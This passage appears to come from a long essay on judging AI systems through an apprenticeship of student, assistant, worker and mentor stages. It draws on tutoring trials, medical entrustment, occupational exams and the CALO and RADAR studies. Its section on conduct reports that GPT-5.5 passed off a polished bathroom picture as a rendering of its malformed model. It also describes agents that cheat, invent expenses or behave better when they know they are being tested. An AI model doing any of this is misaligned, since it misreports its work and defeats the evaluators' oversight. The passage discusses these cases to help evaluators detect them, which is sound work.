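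Course ratings and measures of student engagement did not change detectably, so an evaluator who relied on either would have missed the improvement. Li and colleagues can't tell which of the 33 types of AI activity worked, and the instructors deserve part of the credit. For someone choosing a mentor, the trial is evidence that a good teacher with AI can improve a course, but not of what the same AI would do without the teacher.

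Long trials also lose participants. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found an effect of 0.33 in a trial of an AI tutor for school science, but only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the last one. A third of the comparison group and just over a quarter of the AI group had dropped out. If weaker students were more likely to leave one group than the other, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Dropout could easily be worse over a year-long apprenticeship, so the evaluator should also try to test the clerks who quit.

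### METIS, a research mentor

Research supervision is closer to an apprenticeship than exam tutoring is, because the student has to produce something new. *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI mentor meant to take undergraduates from a first idea to a publishable paper. The mentor searches the literature, checks research methods, remembers earlier conversations and adapts its advice to six stages of a project.

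Kumar and colleagues wrote 90 requests that a student might make, such as one for a six-month research plan with little computing power. Three language models compared METIS's answers with those of other systems. Leaving out ties, they preferred METIS to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of cases and to GPT-5 in 54%. With so few requests, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. The models also scored the answers from a student's point of view, for example on how clear and practical the next steps were. In five longer conversations, METIS finished 0.09 points ahead of GPT-5 on a two-point scale, although GPT-5 reached the pass mark with its first reply every time.

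Comparisons like these cost little to run, and developers can repeat them after every change to find faults such as invented references or plans that a student has too little time to carry out. But they produce ratings of explanations, not measurements of learning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour long answers and models from their own family. METIS also adds two short passages to each reply giving the reasoning behind its advice, and the scoring took these into account, so the test partly rewarded a design feature. Above all, a model playing a student can't show whether a real undergraduate would plan a better experiment next term.

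Fifty human testers rated METIS 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and 90% said they would use it again, but the study had no comparison group. A proper test would assign undergraduates at random to METIS, an ordinary chatbot or a human supervisor. The following term, each student would plan a new project alone, and researchers would grade the plans without knowing which mentor each student had.

### One AI teaching another

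Software learners make some of this easier, since identical copies of a model can take different lessons. The evaluator can then measure transfer by testing every copy on the same new problems. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) used a teacher model to write practice tasks and supply most of the records for training a student model. After training, the student solved exam tasks it had never solved before. It also more than doubled its pass rate on a set of course exercises, but almost all of the gain came from exercises that needed a single idea. Its pass rate on exercises that combined several ideas stayed near zero. People had written both the exam and the exercises, so the student had learned a little more than how to solve the teacher's own problems.

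*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a student trained on a teacher's answers with another trained on the answers and the reasons for them, to isolate the value of explanations. Both students then answer altered questions without the explanations. The design is neat, but it scores how closely the student matches the teacher's answers, so a student that copies the teacher's mistakes gets full marks. To measure mentoring, an evaluator should mark the student's answers for correctness.

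A model can also pick up a skill that nobody has explained to it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to count letters, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. The teacher then answered unrelated requests, and the experimenters trained another copy of the original model on those answers. This student got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6%. A student from a different family of models scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. That model could learn the skill, however, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

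If an AI teaches only close copies of itself, their improvement may be weak evidence that it can mentor others, because copies can learn from it in ways that people cannot. The evaluator should include learners built on different models, and people too if the system is meant to train them.

### Does mentoring have to come last?

People usually become mentors after years of work, and Forbus's stages suggest the same order, but AI has not followed it. Northcutt and colleagues cite reviews, one from 2011, in which some computer tutors taught about as well as human tutors, long before AI could do a whole job. Weitekamp and colleagues also tested models as tutors in TutorGym without requiring them to have held a job.

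More surprisingly, software that only gives feedback on a simulation can evidently teach part of surgery, which it could not perform itself. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, medical students practised removing a tumour in a simulator, with feedback from software, instruction from a human expert, or neither. The review *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reports that the software's students got better performance scores than the expert's, but it also covers a larger trial that found no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four studies and finds a small advantage for AI, with low certainty.

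Being good at a job also doesn't make someone good at teaching it. Experts often can't explain how they do their work because the steps have become automatic. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* includes an experiment that gave novice tutors written guidance based on experts' unspoken knowledge. The experiment measured how useful and caring the novices' replies were but didn't test any students, so it can't show that the novices taught better. It does suggest that the worker and the mentor need not be the same system.

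A defender of the usual order could reply that mentoring in a trade is harder than tutoring in a classroom, where a maths tutor has a syllabus and problems with known answers. A bookkeeper training a clerk needs working knowledge of the trade to choose which of the shop's real accounts to hand over, judge which mistakes can wait, and step in before a wrong payment goes out. Even in the surgical simulator, where the task was fixed and software could measure performance, 22 of the 23 students taught by the software said they would prefer to have both the software and a human expert.

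The reply is convincing that a trade mentor needs working knowledge, but less convincing that the mentor must have gained it by doing the job. An AI might get that knowledge from other agents' records. The evaluator could test this by saving one copy of the bookkeeping system after its lessons and another after six months of keeping accounts. Each copy would train a randomly chosen group of clerks, who would then work alone. If the experienced copy's clerks did clearly better, the evaluator would have good reason to place trade mentoring after autonomous work. Classroom tutoring can be tested much earlier, whether or not the four stages form a single scale.

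When scoring those clerks at work, the evaluator should count successes as a share of opportunities, as with an assistant's repeated mistakes. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 86 maths tutors after training. The software first checked whether a session contained an opportunity to use a skill, such as a student's mistake, and scored the tutor's response only if it did. To give every clerk the same opportunity, the evaluator could put the same duplicate invoice in each pile.

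## When a system should move up a stage

Once a system has done well at one stage, someone has to decide whether it may start the next. If the apprentice bookkeeper has sorted receipts for three months with few corrections, the shop's owner may think about letting it keep the accounts alone. In *Entrustment as Assessment*, the medical educator Olle ten Cate (2016) writes that such a promotion recognises that a trainee doctor can do a piece of work, and gives the trainee both the right to do it without supervision and the duty to do it.

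For a machine, ability, rights and duties have to be settled separately. An evaluator can measure an AI bookkeeper's ability, but only the owner can give it the right to pay suppliers. A person remains responsible for the work, since nobody can sue or dismiss software. An evaluator's certificate should therefore state only what the system did, under what conditions and with how much supervision.

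### Examining German apprentices

Most German apprentices split their time between a company and a vocational school, and finish with an examination based on the work of the trade. According to Rüschoff's *Competence assessment in German vocational education and training*, the chamber responsible for the occupation appoints a board of at least three examiners, with equal numbers of employer and employee representatives and at least one vocational schoolteacher.

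In a 2017 examination for manufacturing technicians, candidates had six and a half hours to build part of a machine from technical drawings. Examiners questioned them while they worked. A 90-minute written paper about the same machine counted for the other half of the grade.

In the practical half, the finished part and its performance were worth 85 points out of 100, the candidate's inspection record 10, and the discussion 5. These weights are reasonable for people, because someone who can build the part can usually explain it too, but a machine might not be able to. If it earned 95% for the part and nothing for the record or the discussion, it would still get about 81 points. An evaluator who uses the examination for AI should publish the three marks separately.

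The OECD's project on AI and skills considered using such examinations to assess machines. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman (2023) argue that the tasks are meaningful in themselves, and that the pass mark shows the minimum a person needs to enter the occupation. The project chose 13 tasks from German and American examinations in six occupations. The tasks included naming groups of teeth, giving a manicure and moving a stroke patient from a bed to a wheelchair.

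In Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 computer scientists estimated in July 2022 whether existing technology could do each of 13 tasks. No machine took the tests. The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%, depending on the task. Most thought that AI could do four of the tasks and couldn't do five, and there was no majority on the other four. Averaged across all the tasks, the most sceptical expert's confidence was 30% and the most optimistic's was 73%, so another panel could easily have reached different verdicts.

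The estimates predate ChatGPT and are no guide to current AI. But the experts asked whether a robot that passed would work alone or assist a person, and that question still matters. The examination certifies that a candidate can do the work, but it doesn't specify how closely anyone should supervise a machine that passes.

### Trusting a trainee with one activity

Medical schools have a method that does specify the supervision. An entrustable professional activity is a unit of work, such as managing patients with cataracts, that a trainee may do unsupervised after showing the necessary competence. Entrustment is the decision to let a trainee do one such activity with a stated, lower level of supervision. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) sets out five levels of supervision, which correspond roughly to the stages of the apprentice's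 path.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest stage for an AI apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Student |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Assistant |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | Assistant |
| 4 | Work unsupervised | Autonomous worker |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | Mentor |

Hospitals can divide the levels further. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* (2024) describes a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. The scale splits level 3 by whether the supervisor checks everything, only the key items, or the key items only when needed. A shop owner could reduce checks on a bookkeeper in the same way.

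A trainee can be at different levels for different activities. In an example from ten Cate and Taylor, a third-year trainee supervises others in one activity and does a second alone, but needs a supervisor nearby for a third and needs one in the room for a fourth.

Supervisors make many small decisions each day about how far to trust a trainee. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (2017) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to sit in while a student questions a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The doctor might decide differently if the patient were a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain.

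A lasting promotion requires more evidence. Supervisors watch the trainee, discuss cases with them and review results such as discharge letters. They may also ask nurses, patients or other trainees for their views. A committee then weighs the evidence. For most small activities, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory observations and two recent satisfactory discussions before it reduces supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend asking trainees in case discussions, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" That question would suit an AI apprentice too.

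Ten Cate and Taylor advise against promoting trainees by numbers alone. A common rule requires 140 supervised colonoscopies before a doctor may do them independently, but in one study, trainees did not all reach a 90% success rate until they had done 500. However, *Ward rounds in internal medicine* (2018) found no gold standard for judging when to entrust a task, and few clear boundaries between the levels. Two committees could therefore place the same trainee at different levels, which is a bigger problem for a scientific measurement than for running a hospital.

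The description of each activity also lists what could go wrong, and this can matter more than the error rate. Suppose an AI bookkeeper gets one payment in 200 wrong, both when paying suppliers and when running payroll, and the owner can catch every mistake by spending three minutes on each payment. If an uncaught supplier mistake takes 5 hours to fix, skipping the checks adds an average of 1.5 minutes of repair work per payment. The owner saves time by skipping them, so the system should move up a stage for supplier payments. If a payroll mistake takes 40 hours to fix, the average is 12 minutes, so the owner should keep checking payroll and the system should not yet move up a stage there.

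### Entrustment for AI

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), propose extending entrustment to the AI tools that medical schools use for tasks such as screening applications. A school would judge a tool's ability at a given task, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles).

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Formatting and summarising are at level 1, playing a patient for a student to interview is at level 3, and helping a committee identify students who need support is at level 5. Level 0 is for work that AI shouldn't do without review, such as grading and admissions. The order depends on how much harm an unreviewed mistake could do. The levels therefore rank jobs rather than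 systems, and the same chatbot could work at levels 1 and 3 on the same day.

Patil and colleagues also write that, unlike a trainee, an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, isn't accountable for what happens, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it. The first point is too strong for agents that store corrections and use them later, although researchers disagree about whether that counts as learning. The risk from updates is a good reason to limit a promotion to the version that earned it.

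In medical entrustment, Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a similar rule, an expiry date for skills that doctors lose without practice. An AI bookkeeper's promotion should expire when a new model is introduced, and the owner could restore it after the new version had handled a set of old cases correctly. This would be much quicker than repeating a human apprenticeship.

Accountability matters most at the top of the scale. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility* (2026) argues that AI can't supervise doctors, because supervision requires contextual judgement as well as ethical and legal responsibility. Similarly, an AI mentor might teach clerks very well but be unable to answer for their mistakes. Passing the mentor stage is therefore evidence that a system can teach, but a person would still have to take responsibility for the clerks.

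### Do the stages form a scale?

If the four stages form a strict order, every system that passes one stage can also pass all the earlier ones. Psychologists call a set of tests with this property a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Questions about height work this way, because anyone taller than 180 cm is also taller than 170 cm and 160 cm. You can therefore work out each answer from the number of "yes" answers.

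Four tests with two possible results each can produce 2⁴, or 16, patterns. Only five fit a strict order:

- no passes
- student only
- student and assistant
- student, assistant and autonomous worker
- all four

To measure how well real results fit, an evaluator can count the fewest results that would have to change for every system to have one of these five patterns. If *E* is that number and *N* is the number of systems, the coefficient of reproducibility is

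*R* = 1 − *E* / (4*N*)

Researchers conventionally look for an *R* of at least 0.90. Random results would give about 0.80. If each of the 16 patterns occurred once, as random results would produce on average, changing 13 of the 64 results would make them all fit, so *R* would be 1 − 13/64.

The evaluator also has to give every system all four tests, including those for stages it hasn't reached. If a failure ended the trial, only the five orderly patterns could appear, and the scale would look perfect even if the order were wrong.

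Nobody has tested one system on all four stages, so the table combines results for different systems. The verdicts also depend on the choice of pass marks.

| Stage | Feedback software for a surgical simulator | General-purpose AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Fail: a teacher can't give it lessons | Unclear: the best agent completed 47.7% of the assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* |
| Assistant | Fail: it can't help with an operation | Pass in software and research |
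| Autonomous worker | Fail: it can't operate | Fail: the best agent completed 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Mentor | Pass in some trials | Pass in an hour of exam tutoring |

Neither column fits the strict order, because both include a pass at the mentor stage after a failure at the autonomous worker stage. An hour of exam tutoring may well be much easier than training a clerk, and a harder test may well turn the mentor-stage pass into a failure. But that would also mean an evaluator can create or remove the order by choosing easier or harder tests.

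The OECD's capability indicators have a similar problem. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), the levels on each scale are ordered by difficulty, and the rating describes the best AI available. A single system may still lack some of the abilities at or below that level. The apprentice's path tests single systems, so the evaluator should publish all four results instead of only the highest stage passed, though the order of the stages would still be useful as a precaution.

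### General promotion or trade by trade?

A system that has earned promotion as a bookkeeper may still be a poor receptionist. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists 14 abilities that might occur separately in machines. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's abilities with what different occupations require, and finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing, administration and other work that people can reduce to explicit rules.

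It is safest to promote a system separately in each activity, and the evaluator could certify it for a trade once it had passed in all the essential ones. This would also be more useful to employers than a general promotion. The shop's owner needs to know whether the system can do payroll, but a general certificate might rest mostly on its skill at programming.

A claim about human-level AI needs evidence from many trades. If an evaluator draws trades at random from the 325 that Germany recognised in 2020, and the system passes in the first 10, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 26% of the others. After 30 passes in a row the figure falls to about 10%, and after 59 to about 5%. Even then, the sample would miss much human work, because entry examinations are less common in management, sales, farming and unskilled jobs, as Staneva and colleagues note.

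### From a pass to human-level AI

Suppose that a system has passed all four stages in a large number of trades. The argument that it has reached human level would then depend on five premises:

1. The system did the work itself, without cheating or help from specialists.
2. The tasks in each trial were a fair sample of the trade.
3. A system that can do those tasks can also do the rest of the trade.
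4. The trades were a fair sample of what people do.
5. The pass marks were at least as high as normal human performance.

Careful design can secure most of these, but the third is hard to defend for a machine. Examinations for people leave out abilities that nearly all candidates share. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) gives the examples of navigating a complicated place, understanding basic language and knowing the basic rules of the world. A bookkeeping examination doesn't ask whether a supplier who died in March can sign an invoice in May, because a person who didn't know would never have reached the examination. A machine could pass it without anyone having checked whether the machine has these abilities.

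Rüschoff makes the related point that a machine trained on the answers to an intelligence test can get a high score that no longer predicts anything else. Rüschoff's claim that AI lacked common sense is out of date as a general description of language models, but evidence that a test predicts performance in people still doesn't establish that it does so in machines.

Practical examinations are less vulnerable. If a machine builds the part from the drawings, it can build that part, whatever else it can't do. Staneva and colleagues make this argument for using occupational tasks, but they accept that success at one task is weak evidence of success at others. Their argument therefore supports a narrow certificate but doesn't defend the third premise.

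A better reply is that the later stages test the missing abilities through real work. A student may never have to think about a dead supplier, but a bookkeeper keeping real accounts may receive an invoice from one. Colleagues would also soon notice if a worker couldn't understand an ordinary request. This is a strong reason to include real work in the test, and an advantage of the apprentice's path over a written exam.

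The reply is weaker for rare events. A situation that arises about once a year has an 8% chance of coming up in a given month, so a one-month trial would usually miss it. The evaluator can add such cases to the trial. The OECD suggests looking for tests of basic abilities in research on animals, child development and brain damage, where scientists can't assume that every subject has these abilities. An evaluator could give these tests before the apprenticeship and plant versions of them in the later work.

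### Conduct as a condition of promotion

A capable bookkeeper who hides mistakes shouldn't work alone. Ten Cate lists four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability and humility, by which he means knowing one's limits and asking for help. An evaluator can look for the same qualities in an AI apprentice's behaviour without deciding whether it has a character.

Forbus expected people to learn to trust complex AI systems through experience, as they learn to trust working dogs, draft horses and human colleagues. Engineers usually test a product against a specification, but he wasn't sure what that would mean for a system that had learned one organisation's habits as an apprentice. His view is plausible for everyday reliability, since an owner who has worked with an AI bookkeeper for a year knows a lot about how it handles ordinary invoices.

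Experience is less useful for detecting rare misconduct. Suppose two AI bookkeepers do equally good work when they are honest, but one cheats in 1% of jobs and the other in 4%. They could get the same score on a test of ability, so the evaluator has to measure cheating separately.

An evaluator who looks only at results may even reward cheating. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of a rendering of its malformed model, and the picture could have fooled such an evaluator.

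If the bookkeeper that cheats in 4% of jobs does so independently each time, an owner who watches 20 jobs closely has a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it cheated in only 1% of jobs, the owner would have to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Records from other shops that use the same version would help, though they can't replace local experience. Ten Cate and Taylor point out that a doctor who has earned promotion at a general hospital may need supervision again after moving to one with more complex patients.

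An agent may also behave better when it can tell someone is testing it. The evaluator should therefore inspect random samples of ordinary work without warning and include some jobs the agent can't finish honestly. If the accounts are £300 short and the missing receipt no longer exists, a trustworthy bookkeeper reports the gap instead of inventing an expense.

Good conduct should be a separate requirement, and extra skill should not make up for failing it. If honesty were worth 10 points out of 100, a highly skilled system that cheated could still pass. Cheating also undermines the evidence of ability. For example, an AI bookkeeper that invents an expense to make the accounts balance hasn't shown that it can balance them correctly.

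### Levels of autonomy

Schemes that rank AI by its autonomy describe how much a system is allowed to do. They can look like the apprentice's path, but they don't describe how much the system has shown it can do. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026), for example, specifies who makes the decision at each level and how closely a person oversees the system. At level 0, the dentist does everything with ordinary tools. At level 1, AI may mark possible problems on an X-ray, and at level 2 it may recommend a treatment, which the dentist accepts or rejects.

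A clinic could move a poor system up such a scale by no longer requiring the dentist's approval, while an excellent system might stay at level 2 because the law requires a dentist to decide. Similarly, OpenAI's research intern works under human direction, but that doesn't show how well it would work alone.

Entrustment connects the two by turning evidence of ability and conduct into permission. The owner of the shop could record both for each activity, as in this invented example:

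| Activity | What the bookkeeper has shown | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting receipts | Three months alone with no serious mistakes | Work unsupervised |
| Payroll | Three months alone on copies of the accounts with no serious mistakes | Prepare payments for the owner to check |
| Answering complaints | Good drafts, with occasional misjudgements of tone | Draft replies for the owner to approve |
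| Training clerks | Its trainees passed a test without help | Nothing yet, because the shop has no new clerk |

The bookkeeper has shown the same ability in payroll as in sorting receipts, but has less permission there because a mistake would do more harm. A researcher measuring progress towards human-level AI should use the middle column, since the owner could change the last column even if the system stayed the same.

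## Reliable measurement with people in the loop

The owner's record of what the AI bookkeeper has shown comes from one shop and one owner. Another owner might explain things better or check the work less carefully, and the same system would get a different record. A test has people in the loop when its score depends on what human participants do during it. Such a test is hard to repeat because, unlike software, a mentor can't be restored to a starting state.

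### Mentors differ, and they change

A gifted teacher can make a mediocre system look good. If an evaluator gives one AI bookkeeper to a patient mentor and another to a hurried one, the first may produce better accounts because of its mentor. The usual remedy is to have every mentor work with both systems, so that a mentor's strengths and weaknesses affect both scores, but this doubles each mentor's work.

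Some mentors also suit one system better than another. A mentor who writes very short notes may do well with a system that asks questions and badly with one that guesses. An evaluator can detect this only by testing each system with many mentors, who are expensive to recruit.

Mentors also improve with practice and adapt to the system. By the fourth week, a bookkeeper may have learned to name the exact file and column in every request because the system otherwise fails to find them. The accounts improve even though the system has learned nothing. To check for this, the evaluator can bring in a new mentor at the end to work with both the experienced system and an untaught copy. If the two systems do equally well, most of the improvement probably came from the first mentor's learning. The check requires a second mentor's time, including time to get to know the shop.

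When mentors try two systems, half should start with each, so that practice helps both equally. This doesn't work if mentors learn habits from one system that they wouldn't learn from the other. Mentors who start with a system that needs detailed requests will probably keep writing them for the second system, which then gets better instructions than a newcomer would have given it. A practice period before scoring reduces the problem, but the evaluator has to pay for hours that produce no results.

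### The Eliza effect and Clever Hans

The Eliza effect is the tendency to credit a machine with understanding it doesn't have. It is named after ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's own words into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, was startled that people confided in it. Forbus calls the effect a common problem in evaluating AI. A mentor who says that the AI bookkeeper "really knows our suppliers" may be reacting to its friendly tone, and may check its work less carefully as a result.

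The remedy is to score the accounts and ignore the mentor's impression of them. This is easy when the accounts have to match a bank statement. Scoring a letter to an angry supplier takes more work, since independent markers have to read it and may disagree.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Without realizing it, people tensed slightly as he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, which was his signal to stop.

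Mentors can give cues in writing, even to a system that can't see them relax. If a bookkeeper asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong entry, a system that changes its answer whenever it reads those words will seem to find its own mistakes. The mentor can detect this by asking the same question after some correct entries, chosen at random. If the system changes right answers as readily as wrong ones, it is following the cue.

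At the student stage, the evaluator can also have someone who doesn't know the answers give the final exam, though that person can't clarify a badly worded question. This is impractical at the assistant stage, because a mentor has to know what good accounts look like to supervise the work. The evaluator can instead record the whole conversation and count hints as help, but someone then has to read it all.

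### Blinding, hidden help and new models

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which system or treatment they have. Without it, a mentor who has heard that one AI bookkeeper is more advanced than another may try harder with it or forgive its mistakes. An evaluator can give two AI systems the same name and interface, but their speed and style may still reveal which is which. Slowing the faster system to match the other would hide the difference in speed, but it would also remove a real advantage.

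It is harder still to hide whether an assistant is a person or a machine. The evaluator would have to restrict both to typed messages and slow the machine down, and the machine would in effect have to pass a Turing test as well as do the bookkeeping. Blinding the markers is much more practical, if someone first removes any comments from the accounts that reveal who or what prepared them. Asking participants at the end to guess which system they had is an easy way to check whether the blinding worked.

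Developers are another source of unrecorded human help. Forbus's condition that experts make no adjustments is hard to enforce when the system runs on the developer's own computers. An independent organisation could run a frozen copy and log every change. The developer would then have to trust outsiders with valuable software and leave known faults unrepaired until the trial ended.

Freezing the system protects a long study from model updates, but by the end the results may describe a product that nobody uses any more. The evaluator can instead run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks with the same mentors. If the new version scores half a point higher during the overlap, the evaluator can adjust for that difference when comparing scores from before and after the update. The mentors have twice as much supervision to do during the overlap, and any error in the half-point estimate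 carries over into every comparison between the two versions.

### CALO's week of learning

DARPA, the military agency behind the "electronic student", faced many of these problems in the 2000s, when its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme funded two office assistants, CALO and RADAR. The programme focused on what its researchers called learning "in the wild", meaning learning through ordinary use. It counted if RADAR asked its user how many people a room held and remembered the answer, but not if someone copied the specifications of every building into it at once. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute adds that the system should work without tuning by experts or special training for users.

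CALO stands for "cognitive assistant that learns and organizes". SRI International coordinated the work of 25 universities and companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Software that learns from users* (2007). The voice assistant Siri later grew out of the project.

*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) describes the yearly test of the part of CALO that scheduled meetings. Participants did their regular work with CALO for a week, in a special location instead of their usual offices. They also received guidance, such as to arrange and attend a certain number of meetings. An independent evaluator then compared a version of the system that kept what it had learned during the week with one that had that learning removed.

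The developers knew about 60 question templates on time management in advance, but not which ones the evaluator would choose or with what details. In the project's second year the evaluator chose nine and filled in each in three ways. One template asked CALO to rank several possible times for a meeting. An arbitrator who could see everyone's calendars and preferences, and could question the participants, decided on the best order. The evaluator then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

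score = 2 × (τ + 1)

The scores therefore run from 0 to 4, but a system that ranks the times at random will average 2. Other questions had a similar flaw. If a question has two possible answers, a version with no learning that always chooses A has a 3 in 8 chance of being right on exactly two of three variants. Berry and colleagues note that it would then score 67%, more than the target for the version that had learned. The evaluator could have asked more variants of each question to reduce the role of luck, and reported how far each score was above guessing.

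For legal reasons, the participants in the CALO test came from the developers' own institution, and they may have been more forgiving of bugs than ordinary office workers would be. CALO could also learn only while people were able to use it. When other parts of the software took up too much memory, the scheduler slowed down and had less chance to learn. A poor score could therefore mean that the learning methods were weak or that the program was unpleasant to use. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) concludes in retrospect that the evaluation gave too little weight to whether the assistant was useful and usable.

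### The RADAR experiment

In CALO's test, people supplied the experience and the software answered the questions. The RADAR project, whose system helped office workers with tasks that arrived by e-mail, also had people use the trained system to do a job. Junior team members, most of whom knew little about machine learning, trained it, and then paid volunteers from outside the project used it.

*The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes a test in which each volunteer took over from the absent organiser of a four-day conference with more than 130 talks and posters. Most of the rooms had become unavailable for a day and a half. In two hours, the volunteer had to deal with 107 e-mails, 42 of them irrelevant, while rebuilding the schedule, correcting the website and writing a briefing for the conference chair. One group used ordinary office software, another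 used RADAR without what it had learned from use, and a third used RADAR with that learning.

The design included several of the remedies above. Outside evaluators wrote the crisis, so the developers couldn't prepare RADAR for it. The researchers added invented buildings to a real campus to reduce the advantage of people who knew it. Volunteers ordered catering and equipment through web forms, because an actor playing the supplier might have treated people differently. Experimenters could answer questions only within narrow limits, for example by saying "I cannot tell you where". A panel marked the briefings without knowing which software each person had used.

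The score ran from 0 to 1, with two-thirds of the weight on the schedule and a sixth each on the website and the briefing. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) reports the same sessions again with a revised scoring formula.

| Software | People | Average, first formula | Average, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 29 | 0.507 | 0.452 |
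| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.534 | 0.492 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.633 | 0.605 |

Learning added 0.099 under the first formula and 0.113 under the revised one. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, which is good evidence that what RADAR had learned helped new users. The advantage of RADAR without learning over ordinary software is less certain. On the same data, it was not statistically significant by the usual standard under the first formula, but it was under the second.

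Timing also weakens the comparison with ordinary software. The researchers tested the group that used it in autumn 2005 and both RADAR groups in spring 2006, so a change in the volunteers or the experimenters could have affected the result. Comparing the two RADAR groups avoids this problem, but volunteers took part in sessions of up to 15 people who all used the same software, so a noisy room or an unclear instruction could have affected many people in one group at once. Steinfeld and colleagues found no sign that starting times mattered, but other differences between sessions could have.

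Volunteers also behaved differently depending on their software. Only 28% of those whose software had learning wrote a briefing, compared with 56% of those whose software did not, even though a briefing earned them an extra $4. Steinfeld and colleagues attribute this to how people chose to divide their effort, and not only to a fault in the software that sorted their e-mail. Testing that software by itself would not have revealed the difference.

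Volunteers' ratings would have been a poor substitute for their scores. They found ordinary software easier to use than either version of RADAR, but scored highest with RADAR's learning turned on. RADAR's awkward design probably made it less appealing despite its usefulness, the reverse of the Eliza effect, which can make a machine seem better than it is.

A year later the researchers added a group that used ordinary software with a human assistant, who shared the work and reminded the volunteer of urgent tasks. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008) report in *RADAR* that average scores were 0.409 for ordinary software alone, 0.525 for ordinary software with a human assistant, 0.534 for RADAR without learning and 0.705 for RADAR with learning. By their figures, learning contributed 41% more than it had the previous year.

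A program from 2008 beat human help, which is impressive, but that help came from a stranger and lasted only two hours. An assistant who had worked with the same person for a year would probably have been much more useful. The human assistants also belonged to the research team and knew who they were helping, so the comparison was not blind. Only ten assistants helped the 20 volunteers, so the result is less certain than the number of volunteers suggests.

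The researchers also did not compare copies of RADAR that different people had trained. Their results show how the system performed with many users, but not how much it would have gained from a better or worse teacher.

### How many mentors does a test need?

A simple statistical model shows why ten assistants count for less than 20 volunteers, and how to plan a better test. Suppose that several mentors each supervise two AI bookkeepers, and markers grade the accounts from each session out of 10. The score for system *s* with mentor *m* in session *r* is

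*Y*ₛₘᵣ = μ + *a*ₛ + *b*ₘ + *c*ₛₘ + *e*ₛₘᵣ

Here μ is the overall average and *a*ₛ is how much better or worse than average the system is. The mentor term *b*ₘ is the mentor's effect on every system. The interaction *c*ₛₘ is how well this mentor and system suit each other, beyond their separate effects. The residual *e*ₛₘᵣ covers everything that varies from session to session, such as an unusually messy box of receipts.

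When every mentor tries both systems, *b*ₘ cancels out of the difference between them, because a strong mentor raises both scores equally. The interaction doesn't cancel. If *k* mentors each have *n* sessions with each system, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

SE = √(2*I*²/*k* + 2*R*²/(*kn*))

Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation *I* of 0.3 points and the residual has a standard deviation *R* of 0.5 points. The evaluator can run 40 sessions, 20 with each system.

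| Plan | Interaction part, 2*I*²/*k* | Residual part, 2*R*²/(*kn*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mentors, 5 sessions per system | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 20 mentors, 1 session per system | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.18 |

The residual part is the same in both plans because the number of sessions is the same. The larger group of mentors reduces the error by averaging over more of the matches and mismatches between mentors and systems. With only four mentors, the standard error would never fall below 0.21 however many sessions they ran, so 40 sessions with twenty mentors are better than any number with four.

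The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the evaluator doesn't know *I* and *R* in advance and has to estimate the error from how much the mentors' results differ. Four mentors give a poor estimate, so the 95% margin of error is typically about 0.84 points either way, compared with 0.39 for twenty mentors. If one system were half a point better, the test with four mentors would usually miss the difference.

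An evaluator who ignored the interaction and treated all 40 sessions as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.16 for both plans. That is nearly right for twenty mentors but far too small for four. Evaluators can make the same mistake whenever a few people supply many results, as RADAR's ten human assistants did.

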